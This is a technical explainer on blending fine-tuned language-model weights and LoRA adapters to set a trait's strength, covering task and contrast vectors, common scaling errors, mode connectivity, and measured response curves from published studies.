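# Blending fine-tuned model weights to control the strength of a trait

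## What it means to blend two models' weights

Weight blending makes a new neural network by doing arithmetic on the numbers inside existing ones, called weights. It is one form of model merging. For example, a developer might have two versions of a language model, one trained on formal writing and the other on informal writing. A short program can average their weights position by position and save the result as a third model, which takes no more compute to run than either original. A coefficient, λ, sets how much each version contributes.

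Blending appeals to people who want to set a trait to a chosen strength, because λ can take any value. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, point out that it is hard to describe in a prompt an answer that is 25 percent simpler, and that training a separate model on every mixture of simple and complex text would cost far too much. Blending needs two training runs, after which any setting between the two models can be calculated from their weights. Measurements are still needed to show whether the writing gets steadily simpler as λ increases.

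### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model multiplies lists of numbers by large tables of numbers (matrices), layer after layer. Most of its weights are the entries of these matrices. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which shifts the weights somewhat. The layout stays the same, so each weight in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the original, and it makes sense to subtract or average the two. The symbol θ stands for the whole set of weights.

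Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, which takes a lot of computation when there are billions of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition called an adapter. *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula. A layer that turned its input x into Wx now produces Wx + BAx, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unmodified model. The number of columns in B equals the number of rows in A, and this number is the adapter's rank. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full update has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 64 have about half a million together. According to *Adapters as Data* (2026), public repositories now host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, so people can often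 download the adapters they want to blend.

### The three operations

Interpolation takes two endpoint models, θ₀ and θ₁, and moves along the straight line between them:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁

The result is the first endpoint at λ = 0 and the second at λ = 1. The formula is also defined for λ below 0 or above 1, which puts the weights on the same line but past an endpoint. This is called extrapolation.

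The second operation starts from a difference. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector τ as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights it started from. Anyone can then add a scaled copy to a model with the same architecture:

θ(λ) = θ + λτ

Adding λτ to the starting model θ₀ is the same as interpolating between θ₀ and θ₁. Since τ = θ₁ − θ₀, the result is θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀), which equals (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁. The two operations differ when someone adds τ to a different model, such as one that has since had further training.

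The third operation uses two fine-tuned models that pull in opposite directions, θ₊ trained to show a trait and θ₋ trained to show its opposite. Their difference is a contrast vector:

θ(λ) = θ + λ(θ₊ − θ₋)

In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) built such vectors from pairs of answers in which human annotators had marked one as better. They trained θ₊ on the pairs as labelled and θ₋ on the same pairs with the labels swapped, so the opposite model needed no new data. Subtraction removes the weight changes that the two runs share, whereas a plain task vector keeps them, including any side effects of the training procedure. In *Persona Cartography* (2026), for example, researchers trained adapters to amplify or suppress each of five personality traits, along with a control adapter meant to leave all five unchanged. The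 control still changed how often the model apologised for mistakes it had not made, almost as much as the adapter for agreeableness did.

A layer with four weights is enough to work all of this by hand. Take a base model and two versions fine-tuned from it:

```
base W₀       formal W₁     informal W₂
| 1  0 |      | 1  2 |      | 1  0 |
| 0  1 |      | 0  1 |      | 2  1 |
```

Interpolating halfway from base to formal gives a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The task vector W₁ − W₀ has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and adding half of it to the base gives the same matrix. At λ = 2 the top right entry becomes 4, and at λ = −1 it becomes −2.

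The contrast vector W₁ − W₂ has the rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0). Adding half of it to the base gives (1, 1) and (−1, 1), while interpolating halfway between the informal and formal models gives (1, 1) and (1, 1). Both operations move in the same direction, but interpolation starts from the informal model and the contrast operation starts from the base. Interpolation therefore keeps half of what informal training added to the bottom-left entry, while the contrast operation subtracts half of it from the base.

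A coefficient of 1 therefore does not change the model by the same amount in every paper. If the base were exactly midway between θ₋ and θ₊, a contrast coefficient of 0.5 would reach θ₊, and the value of 1 that Liang and colleagues used in their main comparison would move the model twice as far from the base. Real models are not arranged so exactly, but *Persona Cartography* reports that each trait's amplifying and suppressing adapters point in partly opposite directions. When they do, the contrast vector is longer than either task vector alone.

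The technique grew out of weight averaging. Around 2022, Wortsman and colleagues, and separately Matena and Raffel, showed that combining the weights of several models fine-tuned from one pretrained model could improve performance. Ilharco and colleagues then isolated the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, called a task vector, and added, negated and recombined these vectors. In an early demonstration, they subtracted a task vector to make a model's output less toxic. Zhang and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to adapters the next year. These researchers mostly looked for the single coefficient that scored best on held-out data. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis instead studied how the text changes across the whole range between the endpoints. The contrast vector of Liang and colleagues borrows from activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations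 while it runs and leave the weights unchanged.

### Two errors with adapters

An adapter sits on disk as two thin matrices, but the model only ever uses their product. Arithmetic on the thin matrices is therefore not the same as arithmetic on the weights. The formal and informal models above differ from the base by one rank-1 adapter each:

```
B₁ = | 1 |    A₁ = | 0  2 |    B₁A₁ = | 0  2 |
     | 0 |                            | 0  0 |

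B₂ = | 0 |    A₂ = | 2  0 |    B₂A₂ = | 0  0 |
     | 1 |                            | 2  0 |
```

The average of the two products has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is the correct halfway update. Now average the thin matrices first. B becomes a column of two halves, A becomes the row (1, 1), and their product is

```
| 0.5  0.5 |
| 0.5  0.5 |
```

The two entries that training did change are half the size they should be, and the two on the diagonal, which neither run touched, have moved as well. For a general λ, blending the thin matrices gives

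(1 − λ)²B₁A₁ + λ²B₂A₂ + λ(1 − λ)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last bracket holds the cross terms, each of which multiplies a B from one training run by an A from the other. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls these products "chimeric" because they correspond to no adapter that anyone trained. They are zero at both endpoints and peak in the middle, so checking only the endpoints would not catch the mistake.

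In federated learning, many parties train copies of a model on their own data, and a server averages the results. The parties train only the thin matrices, and there is a practical reason to average these separately. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) explains that a server could average the products of the matrices instead, but could not then split the result back into the same thin matrices for the next round.

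How much harm comes from averaging the thin matrices separately depends on the adapters. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) compares this method with averaging the products, using image classifiers and adapters for eight tasks. On the smallest model, mean accuracy across the tasks was 62.4 percent with separate averaging and 74.1 percent with averaged products. The middle model scored 66.3 and 75.9 percent, and the largest 75.7 and 79.8, a much smaller gap. Eight adapters are a hard case because they produce 56 cross terms and only 8 correct products. Zhang and colleagues also added the thin matrices separately, but on a small test of textual inference their merged adapter scored 5.2 points above the average of the two originals. They had started both adapters from the same random A. If the two A matrices stayed identical, the cross terms would do no damage, because averaging the B matrices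 and multiplying by the shared A gives exactly the average of the products.

Doubling B₂ and halving A₂ leaves the informal adapter's product, and so the informal model, unchanged, but it changes the separate average to the rows (0.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, a technical report written with an AI model, describe the general case, in which infinitely many pairs of thin matrices give the same product. A separate average therefore depends on which pair happens to be stored. Multiplying each pair before averaging avoids this problem.

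The second error, which can occur with just one adapter, is multiplying both B and A by λ, which makes the update λ²BA instead of λBA. A coefficient of 0.5 then gives a quarter of the update, and a coefficient of 2 gives four times as much. At λ = −1 the two minus signs cancel and the update is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues noticed this case and negated only B, which fixes the sign but not the size if both matrices are still scaled by λ.

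Software can hide the error of applying the coefficient to both thin matrices, which squares it in their product. The default LoRA method in the adapters library does this, according to AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* page. A second option drops the sign from the coefficient applied to A, but by the formula given, the coefficient's size is still squared. A third merges the products and then factors the result into thin matrices of a chosen rank. The library also normalises coefficients unless the user turns that off.

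The squared coefficient can mislead anyone studying how a trait responds to λ. If a trait grows in proportion to the update, coefficients of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 yield about 6, 25 and 56 percent of the full effect under the faulty scaling, so the plot bends upwards even though the model's response is linear. The formula in Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis applies the coefficient to the products, and *Persona Cartography* scaled the whole update BA, so neither set of results has this flaw.

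### Putting a number on a trait

λ describes weights. To find out what it does to behaviour, an experimenter generates text from each blend and assigns it a trait score. A plot of that score against λ is the response curve.

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis gave each blend 1,000 story prompts, collected three continuations of each, and used a classifier to estimate the probability that a passage was formal, polite, simple, positive or humorous. The classifier was a smaller language model, RoBERTa, trained on held-out portions of the same collections used to train the endpoint models. For simplicity, those collections were short children's stories and chapters of novels, so a high score means that a passage resembles the children's stories more than the novels. Subject matter may well affect that score.

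*Persona Cartography* gave the model a multiple-choice questionnaire called TRAIT and treated the tallied answers as a measure of how the model identifies itself. To measure how the model writes, it used a second language model as a judge, which read the output and rated each trait from −4 to 4. The unmodified Llama model already scored 2 for openness. That left 2 points of room above and 6 below, so an adapter for more openness would soon reach the top of the scale, regardless of how it changed the text.

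Two measures of a trait can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Liang and colleagues scored harmlessness on a small Llama model with both a preference model (a network trained to predict human ratings) and GPT-4o. The preference model gave a rival method, Safe-RLHF, a higher score than their contrast vectors, 5.04 to 3.59. GPT-4o gave the contrast vectors the higher score, 7.89 to 7.48.

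A trait score is also weak evidence of whether a blend still works as a language model, since a garbled passage can contain plenty of polite words. As a separate test, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts ordinary text well, and *Persona Cartography* reports results on standard knowledge and mathematics tests.

### Continuous, monotonic and linear

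Papers often call a response curve "smooth" or "predictable", and those words can cover quite different shapes. Here are three invented curves with the same endpoints:

| λ | Linear | Monotonic, not linear | Continuous, not monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Continuity, which means the curve has no jumps, is the weakest property, and blending provides it almost automatically. The weights move in a straight line as λ changes, and the network's calculations are continuous functions of the weights, so the next-word probabilities and the average score of texts sampled from them cannot jump. The curve can still rise so steeply that the rise looks like a jump on a plot with five points.

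If the curve is monotonic, increasing λ never reduces the trait. If it is also linear, equal steps in λ change the score by equal amounts.

If the target score is 0.50, measuring the two endpoints of the linear curve is enough to pick λ = 0.5. On the second curve, λ = 0.5 gives a score of 0.18, but a search will find the right value, between 0.5 and 0.75, because the curve crosses 0.50 only once. The third curve crosses 0.50 three times, and near some of those crossings a small increase in λ makes the trait weaker.

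Linearity also depends on the scale of the score. A classifier such as the one Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis used computes an unbounded number and then converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. If the unbounded number rises in equal steps, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, so the same texts produce a straight line on one plot and an S-shaped curve on the other. For a single passage, scores that are monotonic on one scale are also monotonic on the other, because the conversion preserves order. Averages over many passages may not be, because a large drop on a few can outweigh small gains on the rest under one scale but not the other.

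## Why the weights between two fine-tuned models still work

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the average of two good networks can be useless. For example, a small network with two hidden units can calculate the absolute value of a number x. Each unit multiplies x by its own weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. With weights of 1 and −1, the first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. With weights of −1 and 1, the units swap roles and the network gives the same answers. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. For λ between 0 and 1, the blend outputs |1 − 2λ| times the correct answer, so the error grows steadily as λ approaches 1/2.

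Blending two language models fine-tuned from the same original rarely fails in this way. The reason also gives some idea of when a trait should change in proportion to λ.

### Low loss along a straight line

Training a language model reduces a number called the loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. If the loss stays low at every point on the straight line between two models' weights, the models have linear mode connectivity.

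In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Jonathan Frankle and colleagues tested for this property. They trained a network partway, copied it, and finished training the two copies separately on the same data in different random orders. They then measured the error of blends between the finished copies. The "error barrier" is the highest error among these blends minus the mean error of the two copies, and the copies are connected if the barrier is close to zero. According to *Model Merging* (2026), standard image networks reach a point early in training after which copies finish in the same connected region.

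For trait blending, the definition of the barrier needs a small change, because the endpoints have different losses on the same text. Suppose a formal model has a loss of 2.0 on formal writing, an informal model has a loss of 3.0, and the loss rises in a straight line between them. Subtracting the mean of the endpoint losses from the highest loss on the path gives a barrier of 0.5, even though the path has no bump. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition that subtracts the λ-weighted average of the two endpoint losses at each point. This gives a barrier of zero here, which is more useful.

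### Why a shared start helps

A hidden layer's ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and the network calculates the same thing with any of them as long as the next layer's weights move with the units. Two networks trained from different random weights needn't end up with the same order, so averaging them mixes units that do unrelated jobs, as in the absolute-value example. Juneja and colleagues cite work by Entezari, Ainsworth and their co-authors suggesting that many networks that look disconnected would be connected after reordering the units of one to match the other.

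Pretraining settles the order of the units before fine-tuning starts, and a small update leaves each unit computing roughly what it did before. If one fine-tuned copy of the tiny network has weights of 1.1 and −1, and another has 1 and −1.2, their average has 1.05 and −1.1. For every input, the averaged network's output is exactly the mean of the two copies' outputs.

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) compared image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with classifiers trained from random weights. The fine-tuned models made similar mistakes, stayed close together in weight space and shared one low-loss region, or basin. The models trained from random weights were farther apart and in different basins. Juneja and colleagues add that loss barriers appeared even between models that had started from identical random weights. For the weights between two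 models to work, the models therefore seem to need some shared training, not just the same initial weights.

Starting from the same pretrained model does not guarantee connectivity. Juneja and colleagues studied many copies of BERT, an early language model, each fine-tuned with a different random seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies did well on ordinary test pairs, but some used a shortcut, answering yes whenever the two sentences shared the same words. The HANS test set reveals this shortcut with pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog", which share the same words even though the second sentence does not follow from the first.

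The researchers blended pairs drawn from the five best and five worst models on the trick sentences. Blends of two good models or two bad ones kept a low loss on the ordinary test, but blends of a good model with a bad one tended to hit a barrier. Similar clusters appeared on two other language tasks. On one of them, detecting duplicate questions, longer training tied models near the centre of a cluster more firmly to it. The seed set the order of the data and the starting values of a new final layer. A text generator usually keeps its pretrained final layer during fine-tuning, so barriers may be less common in text generators.

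### Early evidence from opposed sentiment models

In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, one on positive film reviews and the other on negative ones. For each blend of their weights, they generated 25 short continuations of every prompt. They used one classifier to score how positive the text was, another to score its grammar, and the larger GPT-2 XL to measure its perplexity.

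Perplexity stayed stable from the negative endpoint to the positive one, and the positive score rose smoothly. The score kept rising for some distance past the positive endpoint, while perplexity and grammar remained stable. As λ increased, the probabilities of next words after "The movie was" that led to positive sentiment rose throughout, and those of negative words fell.

One proposed reason a trait can get stronger past the endpoint is that training minimizes loss on positive reviews, and the weights with the lowest loss need not produce the most positive text.

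A second experiment blended two models that had not started from the same weights. The researchers trained a new model from scratch on web pages, using the same architecture as a small model called DistilGPT-2, and blended it with DistilGPT-2. Every blend failed at basic language tasks, and grammar scores were high only for the two original models. Some blends had lower perplexity than either original, but only because their text had become repetitive. Low perplexity can therefore be misleading when researchers measure it on a model's own output.

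Rofin and colleagues attribute the failure to distance, because the weights of the two independently trained models differed much more than those of a model and its fine-tuned version. Their experiment can't show whether distance or reordered units caused the failure, because reordering can also put the weights far apart. The two versions of the absolute-value network compute exactly the same function, but their weights are 2.8 apart. Under either explanation, the successful sentiment blends don't look like a hard test, because the researchers fine-tuned at a very low learning rate for only 1,000 steps, which keeps the change in weights small.

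### What the mathematics predicts

Let z be any number the network calculates, such as the score it gives to the word "excellent" before it converts scores to probabilities. Moving the weights by λτ changes z as follows:

z(θ₀ + λτ) = z(θ₀) + λ ∇z·τ + ½λ² τᵀHτ + …

The gradient ∇z gives the rate at which z changes with each weight, and the first-order term is linear in λ. The Hessian, H, describes how those rates change as the weights move. The second-order term equals ½λ²κ‖τ‖², where ‖τ‖ is the length of the task vector and κ is the curvature of z in its direction. Doubling the length of τ without changing its direction doubles the first-order term and quadruples the second-order term. For a short update, z should therefore change almost linearly with λ, unless the curvature is unusually large or the first-order term is close to zero.

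Some of this curvature comes simply from having several layers. Take two layers with weights W₁ and W₂, with nothing nonlinear between them, and add λD₁ to the first and λD₂ to the second:

(W₂ + λD₂)(W₁ + λD₁)x = W₂W₁x + λ(D₂W₁ + W₂D₁)x + λ²D₂D₁x

The last term is the second layer's update acting on the change made by the first layer's update. Each further layer adds a higher power of λ. Rofin and colleagues cite a related finding by Entezari and colleagues that barriers are larger in deeper networks and smaller in wider ones.

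For example, suppose the whole expansion gives a change in z of 4λ − 0.5λ². An experimenter who measures only the endpoints, λ = 0 and λ = 1, would draw a straight line from 0 to 3.5.

| λ | Actual change in z | Straight line through the endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.875 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 6 | 6 | 21 |

To second order, the distance between the line and the curve is ½κ‖τ‖² times the size of λ(1 − λ). That size is at most 1/4 between the endpoints, but it reaches 2 at λ = 2 or λ = −1, and 12 at λ = 4. This is why interpolation can look linear when extrapolation along the same line does not. In the example, the curve also reverses direction after λ = 4, so increasing λ further starts to undo the effect. Subtracting τ does not simply reverse the effect of adding it, because the second-order term keeps its sign when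 λ becomes negative. All these numbers exclude higher powers of λ, which matter more as the blend moves farther out.

Rofin and colleagues applied the first-order part of this argument to sentiment. They point out that their method does not need a constant slope. If adding the positive task vector always raises the score and adding the negative one always lowers it, the trait moves in a consistent direction as the coefficients change, though not necessarily in proportion to them. To first order, the effects of several task vectors also add up, but limiting each effect to its own kind of input requires a further property called weight disentanglement.

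Linear outputs would also explain the low loss. The usual training loss is a convex function of the scores a network gives to its possible answers, so averaging two sets of scores never produces a loss above the average of the two losses. If blending the weights has the same effect as blending the scores, there can be no barrier. Rofin and colleagues compared the two kinds of blending by running the base, positive and negative models together and combining their next-word scores, which takes much more computation than running one blended model. For coefficients between 0 and 1, the curves for positivity and perplexity were almost identical to those from blended weights.

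Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, tested the same idea inside the network. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model on different tasks and recorded each layer's activations. At λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the blended model's activations were close to the same blend of the endpoints' activations, in both direction and size. This held across several kinds of image and text network, even though the endpoints did not have similar losses on the same task, which strict linear mode connectivity requires. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it holds for every network. Their analysis links it to how flat the loss is around the models and how far apart their weights are, much as one would expect from the expansion.

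### Why linear scores do not give linear behaviour

Even if the scores were linear in λ, the strength of the trait in the text would not be. Like the classifier described earlier, a language model converts unbounded scores, called logits, to probabilities. It uses the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the model is choosing between a word that shows the trait and one that does not, and the gap between their logits rises steadily from −3 to 3.

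| λ | Logit gap | Probability of the trait word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 1 | 3 | 95% |

The curve is S-shaped again, but which part of it appears depends on where the gap starts. If the gap runs from −6 to 0 instead, the probabilities are about 0.2, 1, 5, 18 and 50 percent. On a plot, the trait seems to barely change over the first half of the range and then increase quickly, though the logits change at the same rate as before.

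With more than two words, a word's probability may rise and then fall as λ increases. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows, in a simplified model, that activation steering multiplies each word's probability by an exponential factor, which depends on the coefficient and on how strongly the word is tied to the trait. The softmax then rescales the results to add up to 1. The same arithmetic applies to any blend whose logits are linear in λ. Take three words whose logits are 3 for "awful", 1 + 4λ for "good" and −2 + 8λ for "superb". The probability of "good" is 12 percent at λ = 0, 42 percent at λ = 0.5 and 26 percent at λ = 1, because "superb" overtakes it. The trait would therefore appear to peak around halfway if a classifier counted only mild praise, but to rise steadily if it counted only strong praise.

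Researchers who want a straight line therefore plot log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. For two words, this is the difference between their logits. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a linear relation between log-odds and the steering coefficient, assuming that concepts correspond to additive directions in activation space. Blended weights would follow the same rule only where the higher powers of λ are small.

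### How far the linear account holds

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) scaled weight updates in one layer of two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Some updates were LoRA adapters and others were direct changes to a single weight matrix. Each prompt had a pair of answers, one showing a trait such as power-seeking and the other showing its opposite. The researchers measured the log-odds between the two answers, which typically changed almost linearly for small scaling coefficients. The curve then bent and flattened.

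Xu and colleagues also tracked the combined probability of the two answers to measure whether the model still produced something valid. This probability was highest near λ = 0 and fell in both directions. Part of the fall could come from the model moving to other acceptable wordings, since the measure counts only two answers. The researchers suggest that large coefficients push activations out of the region that later layers learned to handle. A formula based on this idea fitted most of their curves with R² above 0.95. Because the formula has nine adjustable constants, the good fit is much weaker evidence for this cause than for the shape of the curves.

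Full fine-tuning could leave the linear range sooner than changing only one layer, which avoids most of the cross terms between layers. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, examined how the length of the weight change affects adapters in several layers. They trained LoRA adapters on RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter text classifier, with a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. They compared the fine-tuned model's outputs with those of a linearised version, which keeps only the first-order term.

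The gap between the two versions' outputs generally grew with distance from the starting weights, as expected, but not consistently. On a grammar task, weakening the penalty from its strongest setting to zero increased the distance from 0.28 to 0.96 and the gap from 1.06 to 1.47. On a sentiment task, the distance grew from 0.29 to 2.52, while the gap rose from 1.71 to 3.40 and then fell to 2.79 at the longest distance. The gap did not appear to grow with the square of the distance on either task. However, in the theory that accompanies the experiment, the linearised version has its own weights, so the gap does not directly measure the second-order term.

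Only the strongest penalty clearly reduced accuracy, from about 80 percent to 75 on the grammar task. Developers who plan to blend models may therefore be able to keep updates small without losing much accuracy. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also stress that, without such a penalty, fine-tuning does not always stay in the linear range.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with real weight blends in *First-Order Steering*. To turn adapters into vectors for activation steering, they replace each weight update with its first-order effect on a layer's activations. They identify two errors this introduces and give an upper limit for each.

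One error comes from ignoring the terms beyond first order. It is at most half the squared length of the coefficient vector, times a sum of the largest curvatures between zero and the chosen setting. Halving all the coefficients cuts this bound to a quarter or less. The other error arises because a weight update affects each prompt differently, while a steering vector is the same for all of them. Kunda and colleagues use the average effect over many prompts. The mean squared error from averaging is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between the activations of any two prompts and Q bounds how quickly the first-order effect changes with the activations.

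To see how these errors affect the results, they trained adapters for three habits: using elaborate analogies, answering in bullet points and writing in grand, archaic language. They applied the adapters alone and in combination, and used a classifier to check whether each intended habit appeared. The table gives the average success rates for ordinary weight blends and for the first-order version applied at every layer.

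| Model | Weight blend | First-order version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4% | 76.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 32.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 33.7% |

The first-order term reproduces most of the effect on Qwen but less than half on the other two models, where some habits vanish. Mistral used analogies in 77.5 percent of cases with blended weights and in 0.3 percent with the first-order version. It did better when Kunda and colleagues steered at a single layer, averaging 40.7 percent, so the approximation errors may build up from layer to layer.

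The gap overstates how nonlinear the blends are in λ, because it includes error from averaging over prompts, which real weight blends don't have. Kunda and colleagues also trained a correction that reduces both error limits, and it raised the first-order scores by 4.8 points on Qwen, 2.8 on Mistral and 0.6 on Gemma. These gains aren't a clean measure of curvature either, because the correction adds newly trained weights whenever two or more habits are switched on. They tested only coefficients of 0 and 1, so the results don't show how the habits change in between. Still, blending worked well on Mistral, where the first-order version did badly. A blend can therefore work even when the linear account is inaccurate, so its success is poor evidence that a trait will rise in proportion to λ.

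### Low loss does not determine behaviour

Linear mode connectivity is defined in terms of loss, which is a poor measure of any one trait because it averages over every word in a large body of text. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5, and a trait affects one word in a hundred. If the probability of the correct word in those places falls from 50 to 25 percent, the loss rises by about 0.007 and perplexity goes from 12.18 to 12.27. Halving the probability of those words would therefore be almost invisible in a plot of perplexity against λ.

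A flat loss is therefore compatible with any of the three response curves compared earlier. A blend halfway between a formal and an informal model could write every sentence in a neutral style, or write half its answers formally and half informally. The same uncertainty applies to blends of an instruct model, which answers directly, and a thinking model, which reasons at length first.

When Juneja and colleagues blended two of the BERT classifiers that relied on shared words, the loss on ordinary sentence pairs stayed low at every point between them. On the trick pairs, the loss was much lower in the middle than at either endpoint, so the blends handled those pairs differently from both original models. Accuracy on the trick pairs did not improve as consistently, so some of the drop in loss may come from the blends being less confident in their wrong answers.

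## How a trait's measured strength changes between the endpoints

The theory does not determine the shape of the response curve, so researchers have to build blends at many values of λ and score the text each one generates. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis did this for five writing styles, fine-tuning two Llama-2-7B adapters per style, one for each extreme.

| Style | Training text for λ = 0 | Training text for λ = 1 |
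|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 9,000 extracts from novels | 100,000 children's stories |
| Formality | 104,000 informal web answers | 104,000 formal web answers |
| Politeness | 78,000 impolite texts | 100,000 polite texts |
| Sentiment | 25,000 negative review extracts | 30,000 positive review extracts |
| Humour | 100,000 plain image captions | 100,000 humorous image captions |

They combined each pair of adapters using this formula:

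θ(λ) = θ₀ + λB₊A₊ + (1 − λ)B₋A₋

The first preprint also writes the right-hand side as θ₀ + λθ₊ + (1 − λ)θ₋. This counts the base weights twice, because θ₊ and θ₋ already include them, so the formula above is the correct one for repeating the experiment.

The RoBERTa classifiers described earlier scored each blend's stories. All five scores rose smoothly as λ increased from 0 to 1. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose roughly linearly. For sentiment and humour, changing λ had little effect near one or both endpoints.

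In a revised version of the paper, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis also compare blends with models trained on mixed data. For example, a blend at λ = 0.3 could be expected to score the same as a model trained on 30 percent polite text and 70 percent impolite text. The table gives the average difference between the two scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Sentiment | Politeness | Formality | Simplicity | Humour |
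|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.006 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.157 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0.078 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.129 | 0.078 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.110 | 0.104 |

Blended models scored close to models trained on mixed data for formality, but much less close for humour. A small difference between the two kinds of model is weaker evidence that they match if a style's two endpoints have similar scores, because every blend would then score close to every mixed-data model. A small difference also doesn't show that the trait changes linearly with the blending weight λ, since the mixed-data models' scores may not change linearly either.

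Prompting gave much less control than blending weights. When Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis asked Llama-2-13B-chat for a story with a given score, such as 0.5 for sentiment, the measured scores rose only slightly as the requested number increased.

### How straight the curves are

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, measured how far each curve departs from a straight line. For length, word difficulty, sentence complexity, sentiment and politeness, they had GPT-4o-mini answer 7,000 everyday instructions in two opposite styles and fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each set of answers. They also trained short-answer and long-answer models for mathematics problems and for Python coding tasks. They blended each pair with λ from −0.5 to 1.5.

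To compare styles with different units, they rescaled each curve so that its endpoints scored 0 and 1. If a trait is perfectly linear, its rescaled score equals λ. They measured error as the mean squared difference between the rescaled score and λ. The last column below shows the square root of this error, which is a typical distance from the line as a percentage of the gap between the endpoints.

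| Task and style | Error × 100 | Typical distance from the line |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, sentence complexity | 0.13 | 4% |
| Chat, word difficulty | 0.15 | 4% |
| Chat, length | 1.34 | 12% |
| Chat, sentiment | 1.49 | 12% |
| Chat, politeness | 1.58 | 13% |
| Mathematics, length | 0.10 | 3% |
| Coding, length | 0.31 | 6% |

Wang and colleagues report similar results on two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They also trained mixed-data models, whose errors on the mathematics and coding tasks (2.52 and 3.75) were much larger than those of the blends. A mixed-data model can therefore be a poor guide to where the straight line runs.

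The blends behaved much like averages of the two models' activations. When Wang and colleagues ran both endpoint models together and averaged their activations at every layer, the mean error over the seven tests was 0.67, compared with 0.73 for blended weights. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that blending weights roughly blends activations. Averaging only the final next-word probabilities gave a mean error of 2.20 and worked especially badly past the endpoints.

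The three invented curves from the first section help interpret these errors. The table also gives each curve's correlation with λ, a common measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

| Invented curve | Error × 100 | Correlation with λ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1.00 |
| Monotonic, not linear | 4.3 | 0.92 |
| Continuous, not monotonic | 3.1 | 0.88 |

All of Wang and colleagues' blends had smaller errors than the two bent curves. However, the error measure does not test whether a curve is monotonic. The curve that rises, falls and rises again has a smaller error than the one that always rises, even though a curve that always rises is easier to use for setting a trait.

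The error measure ignores the size of the effect. When Wang and colleagues used prompts to control sentiment, the error was 1.53, about the same as for blending, but they concluded that the prompts had no meaningful effect. Prompting for the other styles gave errors from 22 to 83. The comparison for length is unfair because the prompt they print asks for simple or complex sentences instead of short or long answers.

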